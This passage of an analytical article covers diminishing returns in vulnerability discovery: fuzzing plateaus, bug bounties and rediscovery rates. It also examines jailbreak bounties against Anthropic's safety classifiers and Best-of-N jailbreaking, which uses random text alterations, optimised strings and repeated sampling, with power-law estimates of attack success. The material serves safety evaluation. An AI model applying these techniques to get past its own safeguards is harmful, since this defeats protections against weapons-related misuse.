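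Bug discovery also comes in bursts. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found that many projects had long quiet periods interrupted by rushes of new bugs. OSS-Fuzz strengthens this pattern because it shifts computing power towards the parts of a project where fuzzers are reaching new code.

A single bug can also cause a plateau. If a program crashes on a large share of inputs, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code beyond the crash. Of the 16,211 bugs that the service had checked for this problem, 11% were blocking further fuzzing. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix the blocking bugs, compared with four for the others. Someone watching the discovery curve before a fix might have concluded that the program was nearly free of bugs, and then seen a burst of new ones afterward.

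Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz detected bugs a median of five days after the change that introduced them. That median excludes bugs that no fuzzer has triggered, however long they have existed, because they have no detection date.

### Rules for when to stop

A team that fuzzes a fixed version of a program has to decide when to stop. Shirai and colleagues cite academic advice to run for at least 24 hours, and an industry report that recommends at least a week and ideally 30 days. Going from 24 hours to 30 days is about five doublings, so if Böhme and Falk's law holds, the extra 29 days should yield about five times as many new bugs as the second half of the first day.

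A saturation rule ends a campaign when discovery slows to a set threshold, such as two hours without new coverage, rather than after a fixed period. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes Green Fuzzing, a method that combines coverage saturation with a prediction of which functions are likely to be vulnerable. It ended 24-hour campaigns six to 12 hours early and missed fewer than 0.5 bugs on average. That average counts only bugs the same fuzzer would have found within the 24 hours, and excludes those that would have taken it a month or that it could never have triggered.

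The exponential cost suggests a rule for when to stop fuzzing. In the card example, finding one more bug takes about as many attempts as the team has already made. A team that has spent $10,000 should therefore expect to spend roughly another $10,000 to find the next bug, and it should stop if the bug isn't worth that much to it. The program may still be dangerous at that point, because an attacker who would earn $1 million from a single bug has reason to keep searching for much longer.

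In continuous fuzzing, developers must decide how long to fuzz after every code change. In a paper published in October 2026, Kato and colleagues tried to predict the days on which a project needed more fuzzing than usual. They collected 15,210 days of changes from 15 projects written in C or C++. On 347 of those days (2.28%), developers had introduced a vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz later found. The researchers used a machine-learning model to try to identify those days from 77 measures of the code changes and 11 measures of coverage. The most informative measure was the share of new or altered lines that the regular fuzzing had executed.

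The best version of the model caught about two-thirds of the dangerous days, but roughly 94% of its warnings were false alarms. In an automated system, a false alarm wastes only computing time, so Kato and colleagues simulated five ways of acting on the warnings and compared the resources each required.

| How the system set the amount of extra fuzzing | Extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found, out of 968 | Sessions per vulnerability |
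|---|---|---|---|
| From the number of lines changed, by simple regression | 11,084 | 121 | 92 |
| Median number of sessions that past vulnerabilities had needed | 35,925 | 209 | 172 |
| Random number from the middle half of past cases | 188,985 | 278 | 680 |

The policy that used the fewest sessions found one vulnerability in eight. The random policy found 2.3 times as many but used 17 times as many sessions. Böhme and Falk found the same steep rise in the testing needed to find more vulnerabilities. The simulation also somewhat favors the model, because OSS-Fuzz had found 16% of the vulnerabilities on the day they appeared, and the coverage figures for those days may already reflect the discovery.

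A more basic limit is that the researchers labelled a day dangerous only if fuzzing eventually exposed a vulnerability introduced on it. The model therefore learned to predict what fuzzers find. If fuzzing never exposes a certain kind of flaw, the model would learn to treat the days when it was introduced as safe.

### Whether old code runs out of bugs

Finding and fixing bugs should leave fewer for attackers, and if the supply is limited, discovery in old code should eventually slow. Rescorla looked for this slowdown in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) but could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If the rate is constant, finding and patching vulnerabilities may do little to reduce the number that remain.

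Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied a year later by studying OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline in bug discovery, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version that introduced each one. Eighty-seven were already in the version released at the start of the period. At least 61% of the code in the last version they studied had not changed since then, so the old code still largely determined how secure the system was.

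Reports of those original vulnerabilities fell from 39 to 33 to 15 over three successive periods of two and a half years. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of a decline, but described it as "anything but brisk". The median original vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier paper by Ozment, had estimated from a smaller data set that the supply of vulnerabilities would start to shrink sooner and faster.

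The two findings can be reconciled. If effort is steady and discovery follows Böhme and Falk's law, the rate of discovery is inversely proportional to the time already spent looking. After ten years of searching, the rate would fall by only about a sixth over the next two years. A researcher with a few dozen bug reports could not distinguish this decline from a constant rate, but one with a longer and cleaner record might detect it.

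Neither study measured effort, however. Vulnerability reports do not record how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. A drop from 33 reports to 15 could mean that the remaining flaws were harder to find or that fewer people were looking, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge. They also counted closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other as one, and did the same with fixes that an outside supplier released together. They warn that counting bundled fixes this way could make flaws seem to run out faster than they did.

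Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied a much longer period in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, collecting 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 from nine years of the Firefox browser. They concluded that both had become more secure with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Relative to the amount of code, Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities as OpenBSD.

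### New methods and old plateaus

A plateau shows that one way of searching has stopped finding new bugs. Sometimes the obstacle is in the test equipment. Shirai and colleagues cite a study of stalled fuzzing campaigns that traced 61.7% of the obstacles to the fuzz driver, the small piece of code that passes inputs to the program. Rewriting the driver could restart discovery without any change to the program. Similarly, one practitioner whom Böhme and Falk consulted said that a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power.

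In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model how a method's rate of finding vulnerabilities falls over time. In their model, a method finds C × t<sup>−α</sup> new vulnerabilities per week after t weeks, where C sets the initial rate and α determines how quickly the rate falls. The total number found approaches a finite limit if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. At exactly 1, each doubling of time adds the same number, as in Böhme and Falk's law. In the experiments they cite, simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4, while a varied crowd of human bug hunters had an α of about 0.4.

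They apply the model to FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. From published data, they estimate that 18 days of simple fuzzing had found the equivalent of about 36 bugs. Their figures imply an α of 3, which means the same fuzzer would find only six or seven more even if it ran forever. The curve would look completely flat within a few months. But α depends on the tester as well as the software, so 43 would be the most bugs this fuzzer could find, not the number in FFmpeg.

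In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed, in a line of code that automated tools had executed five million times. The library's decoder gives a number to each slice of a picture and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If someone builds a picture with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets the reserved number and the decoder writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Normal videos have far fewer slices per picture, and a fuzzer that alters files at random is very unlikely to produce a picture with that many.

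The five million executions were good evidence that ordinary videos, and random variations on them, rarely trigger the flaw. They did not show that the line was safe, because coverage records only whether a line has run, not which values it handled. Once a coverage-guided fuzzer had reached the line, its coverage feedback did not steer it toward larger numbers of slices. A model that reads the code can identify that the decoder reserves a number and examine what happens when a slice gets it.

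Claude Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and throughout the later years that Shi and colleagues added. Neither study could count it, because nobody had reported it. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

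## How discovery slows in bug bounties for software and for AI models

Unlike a fuzzer, which searches the same way until somebody changes it, a bug bounty keeps bringing in people who search differently. In 1999, Brady, Anderson and Ball proposed that each tester has a particular mix of skills and habits of thought, and so can find bugs that others would miss. If they are right, a bounty's success depends more on how many people search than on how long each one searches. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues checked the idea in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), using the records of HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations.

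### How soon bug hunters stop finding bugs

The records give the date and amount of each reward in 35 public bounty programmes between December 2013, when HackerOne opened its platform, and February 2016. Maillart and colleagues numbered each hunter's finds within a programme and measured how often hunters reached a k-th find. This frequency fell in proportion to k<sup>−1.85</sup>. Later finds paid better, so the total a hunter had earned by the k-th find grew as k<sup>1.40</sup>. Multiplying this total by the frequency gives the expected payoff, which falls as k<sup>−0.45</sup>.

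| Finds by one hunter in one programme | How often hunters got that far (first find = 1) | Total reward by then (first reward = 1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 25 | 0.35 |

These figures come from fitted curves, which smooth over a lot of variation. To keep the expected payoff constant, a company would have to pay a hunter about 71 times the first reward over ten finds, instead of 25 times. That would be expensive, because its total bill already grows faster than the number of bugs, and a typical programme has paid out about 350 times its first reward by the hundredth bug. Higher rewards also wouldn't help a hunter who has run out of ideas.

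Bug hunters do better by moving on to another programme. Across all programmes, the frequency of a k-th find falls only as k<sup>−1.05</sup>, and the expected payoff rises slightly with each find.

The decline does not show that individual hunters get worse over time. On the same fitted curve, about 28% of hunters who found one bug in a programme went on to find a second, while about 82% of those who found nine went on to find a tenth. Most hunters leave early, and a few keep finding bugs for a long time. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone spent searching, so they could not tell whether hunters stopped because they ran out of ideas or because they lost interest.

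### Newcomers and rival bounties

Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs. This fits the proposal by Brady and his colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The data are records of rewards, so hunters who found nothing probably do not appear in them. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the number of bugs is bound to rise with the number of hunters. A badly secured product with generous rewards would also attract many hunters.

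The typical number of bugs found per week across the 35 programmes also fell with time, in proportion to t<sup>−0.4</sup>, where t is the number of weeks since launch. On that curve, a programme finds 16% as many bugs in its hundredth week as in its first, and the total number found grows by a factor of about 1.5 each time the programme's age doubles. A fuzzer that follows Böhme and Falk's law would find only 1% as many bugs in its hundredth week as in its first.

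The curve fits the data only loosely. It would put about a quarter of a two-year programme's bugs in the first ten weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Maillart and colleagues' own statement that the surge in the weeks after launch accounts for most discoveries. Some programmes behaved quite differently. Twitter's bounty produced bugs at an almost constant rate, and discoveries at the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after its bounty opened.

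The curve also measures time in calendar weeks, but the amount of searching varied from week to week, partly because programmes competed with each other. In a regression on monthly reports, each new programme was associated with roughly one to two fewer reports at each existing programme. A month with few reports at one company may therefore mean only that another company has just launched a bounty. The effect was weaker for the oldest programmes, which Maillart and colleagues had expected to lose the most. They advise organisers to recruit people who have never tried the programme, rather than work to keep the best performers, and to advertise major updates as if they were launches.

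A bounty can also receive few reports because hunters keep the flaws they find to themselves. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* presents an economic model in which each hacker compares the reward with what the flaw would be worth elsewhere, for example in an attack. In the model, a bounty improves security overall but can lead the hackers who remain hostile to search harder. A larger crowd can make the bounty less worthwhile for the company, which may do best to lower its reward as more people join. These results are theoretical, but they show why a lack of reports may not mean a lack of flaws, because the people with the most profitable alternatives have the least reason to report.

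### What duplicate reports reveal

When two people report the same flaw, the company learns something about how many others there are. Suppose two people search separately and find 20 flaws each. If ten flaws are on both lists, the second person found half of the first person's flaws, and so presumably about half of all findable flaws, which puts the total near 40. If only one flaw is on both lists, the same reasoning puts the total near 400. Both estimates are probably too low, because both people tend to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap.

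In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often vulnerabilities in four pieces of open-source software were rediscovered, meaning that at least two different parties had reported them. They looked mainly at serious vulnerabilities.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
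| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

The overall rate was 12.7%. The first version of the study counted some repeat reports from Google's fuzzing system, which files bug reports automatically, as independent discoveries. After corrections, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. The records also miss some real duplicates. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them as a discoverer.

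Repairs distort the figures most. Once a fix is public, hardly anyone reports the flaw again, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix, which can be as little as a week for some open-source projects. This makes estimates from formulas such as Chao1 unreliable. About 1,600 of the Chrome vulnerabilities had one report and about 156 had exactly two, which would give an estimated total of some 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The true total could be far lower, because Google fixed many of the flaws with one report before anyone else could find them, and the data span nine years of changing code.

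Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, avoided this problem by studying flaws that nobody had reported for repair. They had access to a private stock of more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) collected between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reported the study's rates as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The comparable three-month figures from Herr and colleagues are 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

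Much of this gap comes from what each study counted. Herr and colleagues counted matches between any two parties, who might have used the same tools or followed each other to a promising part of the code. Ablon and Bogart counted only matches between one secret stock of exploits and public knowledge, so they missed any rival who found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Somebody had also chosen to develop the flaws in their stock for use, and such flaws may be harder to find. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that hunters rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe bugs and 28.1% of those in the next tier down. Herr and colleagues add that the RAND data were secret and small, with reliable dates for only about 127 vulnerabilities.

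Both 6% and 22% are low, which matters more for judging a test than the difference between them. Most flaws that one party found were not reported by anyone else within a year. Fixing every flaw reported through a bounty probably removes only a minority of the flaws that a separate attacker would find.

### Anthropic's private bounty

Software companies pay for each separate bug, but Anthropic's bounties on its safety classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, were mainly a search for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the original design, one classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

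*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test, a two-month private bounty run through HackerOne. The organisers invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced contractors and some newcomers, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model gave. The organisers offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in all.

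None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have produced a different result.

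Anthropic summarises the effort as more than 3,000 hours, which is roughly the low end of the estimate by Sharma and colleagues (mean 4,720 hours, 90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They calibrated usage logs against the hours participants reported, and they warn that this method may overstate the total.

Two details limit what the bounty shows about a usable product. The classifiers in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a public service. One report also seemed to answer every question, but the team traced it to a programming error that let out up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report because the classifier itself had worked, although an attacker would still have got the text.

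### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a website where, for a week from 3 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. There were eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 conversations over about 3,700 hours. More people may have tried, since the post's chart also gives 339 as the number who passed the first level.

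Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that only one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second case borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

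Anthropic offered no reward at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later decided to pay the other two also, which brought the total to $55,000.

In the first five days there were thousands of conversations a day and no complete success. Complete successes came in the last two days, although Anthropic had not changed the classifiers all week. The difference was that people had been learning for longer. As in the earlier example of an attacker who passes obstacles one at a time, the count of complete successes did not reflect progress on the first seven levels until somebody passed the eighth.

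Participants in the private bounty found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, while those in the challenge found one in 3,700 hours. These results hardly conflict. At the challenge's hourly rate, the private bounty would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. If one counts people instead of hours, with a success rate of one in 339, its 183 participants would have had about a 58% chance of finding none. The private bounty's result was therefore never strong evidence that a somewhat larger group would fail. These percentages are rough estimates, because the rates are based on a single success and the two tests used different questions.

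Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader gave instant feedback, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could check an answer only by following it. A company could also watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update its defences, which Anthropic chose not to do that week. Both points are fair, but they affect how much effort an attacker would need, not whether a universal jailbreak existed. The grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for the fourth question, though Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

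### Bounties on later classifiers

Anthropic then ran bounties against four more versions of the system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares these versions by the number of serious jailbreaks found per attempt. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

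| Safeguard | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| A check on the model's internal activity, backed by a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

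Dividing by attempts is better than reporting hours alone because it accounts for differences in the amount of testing. The rates improve, but the counts are small. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions as testing went on. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions, shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks, and put the classifiers in front of different models.

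Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first system got it to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. One jailbreak got the second system to answer all eight, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty got the last system to do so, in an estimated 1,736 hours. For the third system, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no jailbreak got it to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, a harder standard for an attacker to meet.

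Experts outside the bounty nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for that third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 569,000 attempts made in the bounty had indicated reasonably well what its participants could do, but they were a poor guide to what these experts could do.

### What a count of hours leaves out

The phrase "thousands of hours", which Anthropic used again in 2026 about its model Fable 5, can describe very different searches. The 3,700 hours of the public challenge averaged about 11 per participant, but two people working full time for a year would have produced the same total. The crowd would bring many more ways of thinking, which the HackerOne data suggest a bounty needs, while the pair could follow a difficult idea for months.

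Both kinds of search matter for jailbreaks. If a universal jailbreak typically takes one person 27 hours or more, as it did against the first system in the table, most people who stop after 11 hours will not find one, no matter how many people take part. The private bounty averaged about 26 hours per active participant. An average does not show how long the few most persistent participants searched, so a distribution of hours per person would be more useful than a total.

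The number of participants can also be misleading, because fifty people who try the same published jailbreak will find little more than one of them would. Counting duplicates would help, as it does in software. Organisers could decide when two jailbreaks count as the same, then report how many people found each method independently. If several people found nearly every successful method, the crowd probably found most of what it could, but a second crowd would probably find more if each method had only one finder.

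Testers' skill is harder to measure than their number. Only four of the 339 participants passed every level, so most of the 3,700 hours came from people who did not get that far. Another thousand hours from similar participants would raise the total by more than a quarter but might matter less than adding one more expert. For a claim about a capable attacker, the useful figure is the number of hours spent by people who had broken comparable systems before.

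Pay affects who takes part and how long they stay. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the private bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour, and $55,000 in the public challenge, or about $15 per estimated hour. Most participants earned nothing, and some presumably came for the reputation or the fun. Software flaws can fetch much more. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that Google offers $101,010 for an attack that runs code through its search engine, and Herr and colleagues mention a broker, Zerodium, that advertised millions for flaws in products such as the iPhone's operating system.

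The terms of payment matter too. In the private bounty, an answer earned the reward if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for a stronger attack after reaching that level. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced more powerful jailbreaks. In the public challenge, the announced prizes went only to the first to succeed, so everyone else had a reason to stop once somebody had won.

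Participants in OpenAI's biological bounty now sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders will learn how many people searched, how long they spent and how successful they were only if OpenAI publishes the figures.

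## How repeated attempts turn refusals into failures

People in a jailbreak bounty keep looking for new ideas, but an attacker can also simply repeat the same request. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can refuse a request 999 times and answer it the thousandth time. A setting called the temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so repeating a request gains the attacker very little.

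In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested an attack that relies on repetition. Their program rewrites a request with random capitals, scrambled letters and altered characters, sends it, and repeats until an answer is judged harmful or the attempts run out. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and up to 10,000 variants of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests and GPT-4o to 89%. When sent each request once, unaltered, Claude gave harmful answers to 0.6%. A run of 100 variants per request against GPT-4o cost $9 and drew harmful answers to half of the requests.

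On three models, trying 500 altered versions of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating each one unchanged 500 times. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

### Success after N attempts

Attack success after N attempts, written ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts works. ASR@N can approach 100% even while the share of individual attempts that work stays small.

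Suppose every attempt at every request has the same chance p of getting past the model's refusal. The probability that the model refuses all N attempts at a request is then (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which falls exponentially as N grows. If p is 1 in 11, or about 9%, every seven additional attempts roughly halve the share of requests that the model has refused every time, and almost none are left after 100 attempts.

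However, a model's chance of complying varies between real requests. It may readily explain how to write a rude email but almost never how to make a nerve agent. The Beta distribution can describe many such spreads of chances between 0 and 1, using two parameters, α and β. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the average chance is α/(α + β), which is again 1 in 11. But about a quarter of the requests now have a chance below 1%, and about one in 40 has a chance below 1 in 10,000.

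| Attempts per request | Requests broken if all have the same 9% chance | Requests broken if chances vary | Chance that the next attempt breaks a surviving request, if chances vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 61% | 43% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 79% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | virtually 100% | 93% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | virtually 100% | 98% | 0.005% |

The figures in the last column fall because the attack succeeds early on the easy requests and leaves the hard ones, although no request has become harder. By the time successes are a thousand times rarer, the attack has succeeded on almost every request on the list, but a tester who sees the drop might think it has stopped working.

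### Why varied chances produce a power law

Call one request's chance of breaking on each attempt θ. The request survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>, so the share of all requests still unbroken is the average of this quantity over the spread of θ. Under the Beta distribution, the density of θ is θ<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>β−1</sup>, divided by a constant B(α, β) that makes the total equal 1. Multiplying by (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup> only raises the second exponent, from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The product has the shape of another Beta distribution, and its total is B(α, β + N). The share still unbroken is therefore

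B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When N is large, the last fraction is close to N<sup>−α</sup>, which leaves

share unbroken ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N<sup>−α</sup>

For α = 0.5 and β = 5, the constant in front is 2.18. After 100 attempts, the formula gives an unbroken share of 2.18/10, or 22%. The broken share is therefore 78%, close to the exact 79% in the table. After 10,000 attempts, the unbroken share falls to 2.2%. A relationship of this form is called a power law. In this example, an attacker must make four times as many attempts to halve the unbroken share.

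After N attempts, most of the requests still refused each have a chance of success below about 1/N per attempt. The parameter α describes how tightly the chances for all requests cluster near zero. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one attempt, so the share still refused falls slowly as attempts increase. Böhme and Falk gave a similar explanation for the slowdown in fuzzing.

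The power law can also arise from distributions other than the Beta. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of chances near zero behaves like θ<sup>b−1</sup>. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, they found that each request's own curve was exponential and the power law appeared only in the average. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, whose failures mounted faster than any power law. Every request to it produced a failure within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of almost-safe requests to slow the curve.

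### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the law holds, a tester can estimate α from a small number of attempts and calculate what a more persistent attacker would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues derived the Beta formula for this purpose in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, published in January 2026. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, using the same 159 HarmBench requests and three kinds of attack: random changes to the text, a model trained to write strings that weaken refusals, and a reasoning model that rewrites requests using known strategies. Two automated judges scored the answers, which made 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. The researchers collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curves.

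From only 100 attempts per request, their method predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about six. Using each request's observed success rate as the prediction gave an error of 12.04 points. That approach assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, although by the rule of three its chance of success per attempt could be as high as 3%. A request with a 0.3% chance per attempt has about a three in four chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but only about a one in 20 chance of none in 1,000.

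Their best version of the method needs only the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts and the estimate of α. To predict the share unbroken after N attempts, it multiplies the known share by (n/N)<sup>α</sup>. If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 6% should remain after 1,000. The same rule can predict how many attempts it takes to break a given share of requests. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that the random text changes would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests on the Llama model, and the actual number was 484.

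The estimates of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so attacks with similar success rates at first can have very different rates after many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained string-writer did better than random text changes on the first attempt. After 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the string-writer, according to one of the judges. With the string-writer's α of 0.16, the formula implies that reaching 95% would take about 20 million attempts per request. (The formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that it grows quickly.) Comparing attacks on one attempt per request can therefore misidentify the more dangerous one.

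The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Where the fit was poor, too many requests had chances of success near 0 or 1. Estimates of the attacker's success were more often too low than too high, which makes a model look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models.

One extension covers requests that an attack can never break. If a share π of requests has exactly zero chance of being broken on each attempt, the success rate levels off at 1 − π as attempts increase, instead of approaching 100%. Testers cannot determine π from a run of refusals, because the refusals could reflect a chance of either zero or one in a million.

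### Where the power law breaks down

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, at Harvard, worked out when the share of requests that survive N attempts falls as a power of N and when it falls exponentially. The answer depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the power law continues indefinitely. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing on each attempt, the decline eventually becomes exponential. With a minimum of 1%, for example, no more than about one request in 23,000 would survive 1,000 attempts.

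A strong attack can create such a minimum. Halder and colleagues added optimised strings of near-gibberish to the requests and then sampled repeatedly. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, the unbroken share fell much faster than a power law. On a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, it stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

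Biroli (2026) disputes both parts of this account in *Escaping Alignment*. He attacked small open models with 400 requests, trying up to 10,000 randomly noised versions of each, and found no fixed exponent. The exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. It would also rise somewhat under the Beta law, which settles into its final exponent only once N is much larger than β. The stronger evidence against that law is that Biroli's exponent never levelled off.

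His explanation is that the chances follow a distribution with fewer extremely safe requests than the Beta allows. When he forecast from 100 attempts to 10,000, his estimates of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on each of two models, while the Beta formula's were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. If he is right, the Beta formula predicts that too many requests will stay unbroken in the long run, which would fit the underestimates that Feng and colleagues noticed.

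Biroli also thinks that the switch to an exponential may come from the length of the list. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the average follows that one. A single request always breaks exponentially. When he used longer lists, the switch came later, as it should if he is right. This shows that a short list can produce the switch, but he did not test the optimised strings that Halder and colleagues used, so he has not shown that list length caused the switch in their results.

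These averages matter little to an attacker who wants one particular answer. Each attempt at that request has the same probability θ of succeeding, so the attacker needs 1/θ attempts on average. The curves describe how likely a request picked from the list is to need only a few attempts.

### What saturation means when attackers repeat themselves

When an attacker repeats a fixed list of requests, the discovery curve flattens because few requests have yet to succeed, rather than because few flaws remain, as a software tester would hope. On most of the models that Hughes and Feng studied, nearly every request eventually succeeded, so a low success rate on the first attempt indicated how long an attacker would have to keep trying.

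Not every model has reached that point after 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks or alterations.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully on one attempt | On at least one of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
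| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models always chose the most likely next word for the single attempt and sampled it at random for the 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B failed equally often on one attempt, but their failure rates were ten points apart after 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests had still not produced a failure. The table does not show how many of those would do so after a million attempts or with different wording.

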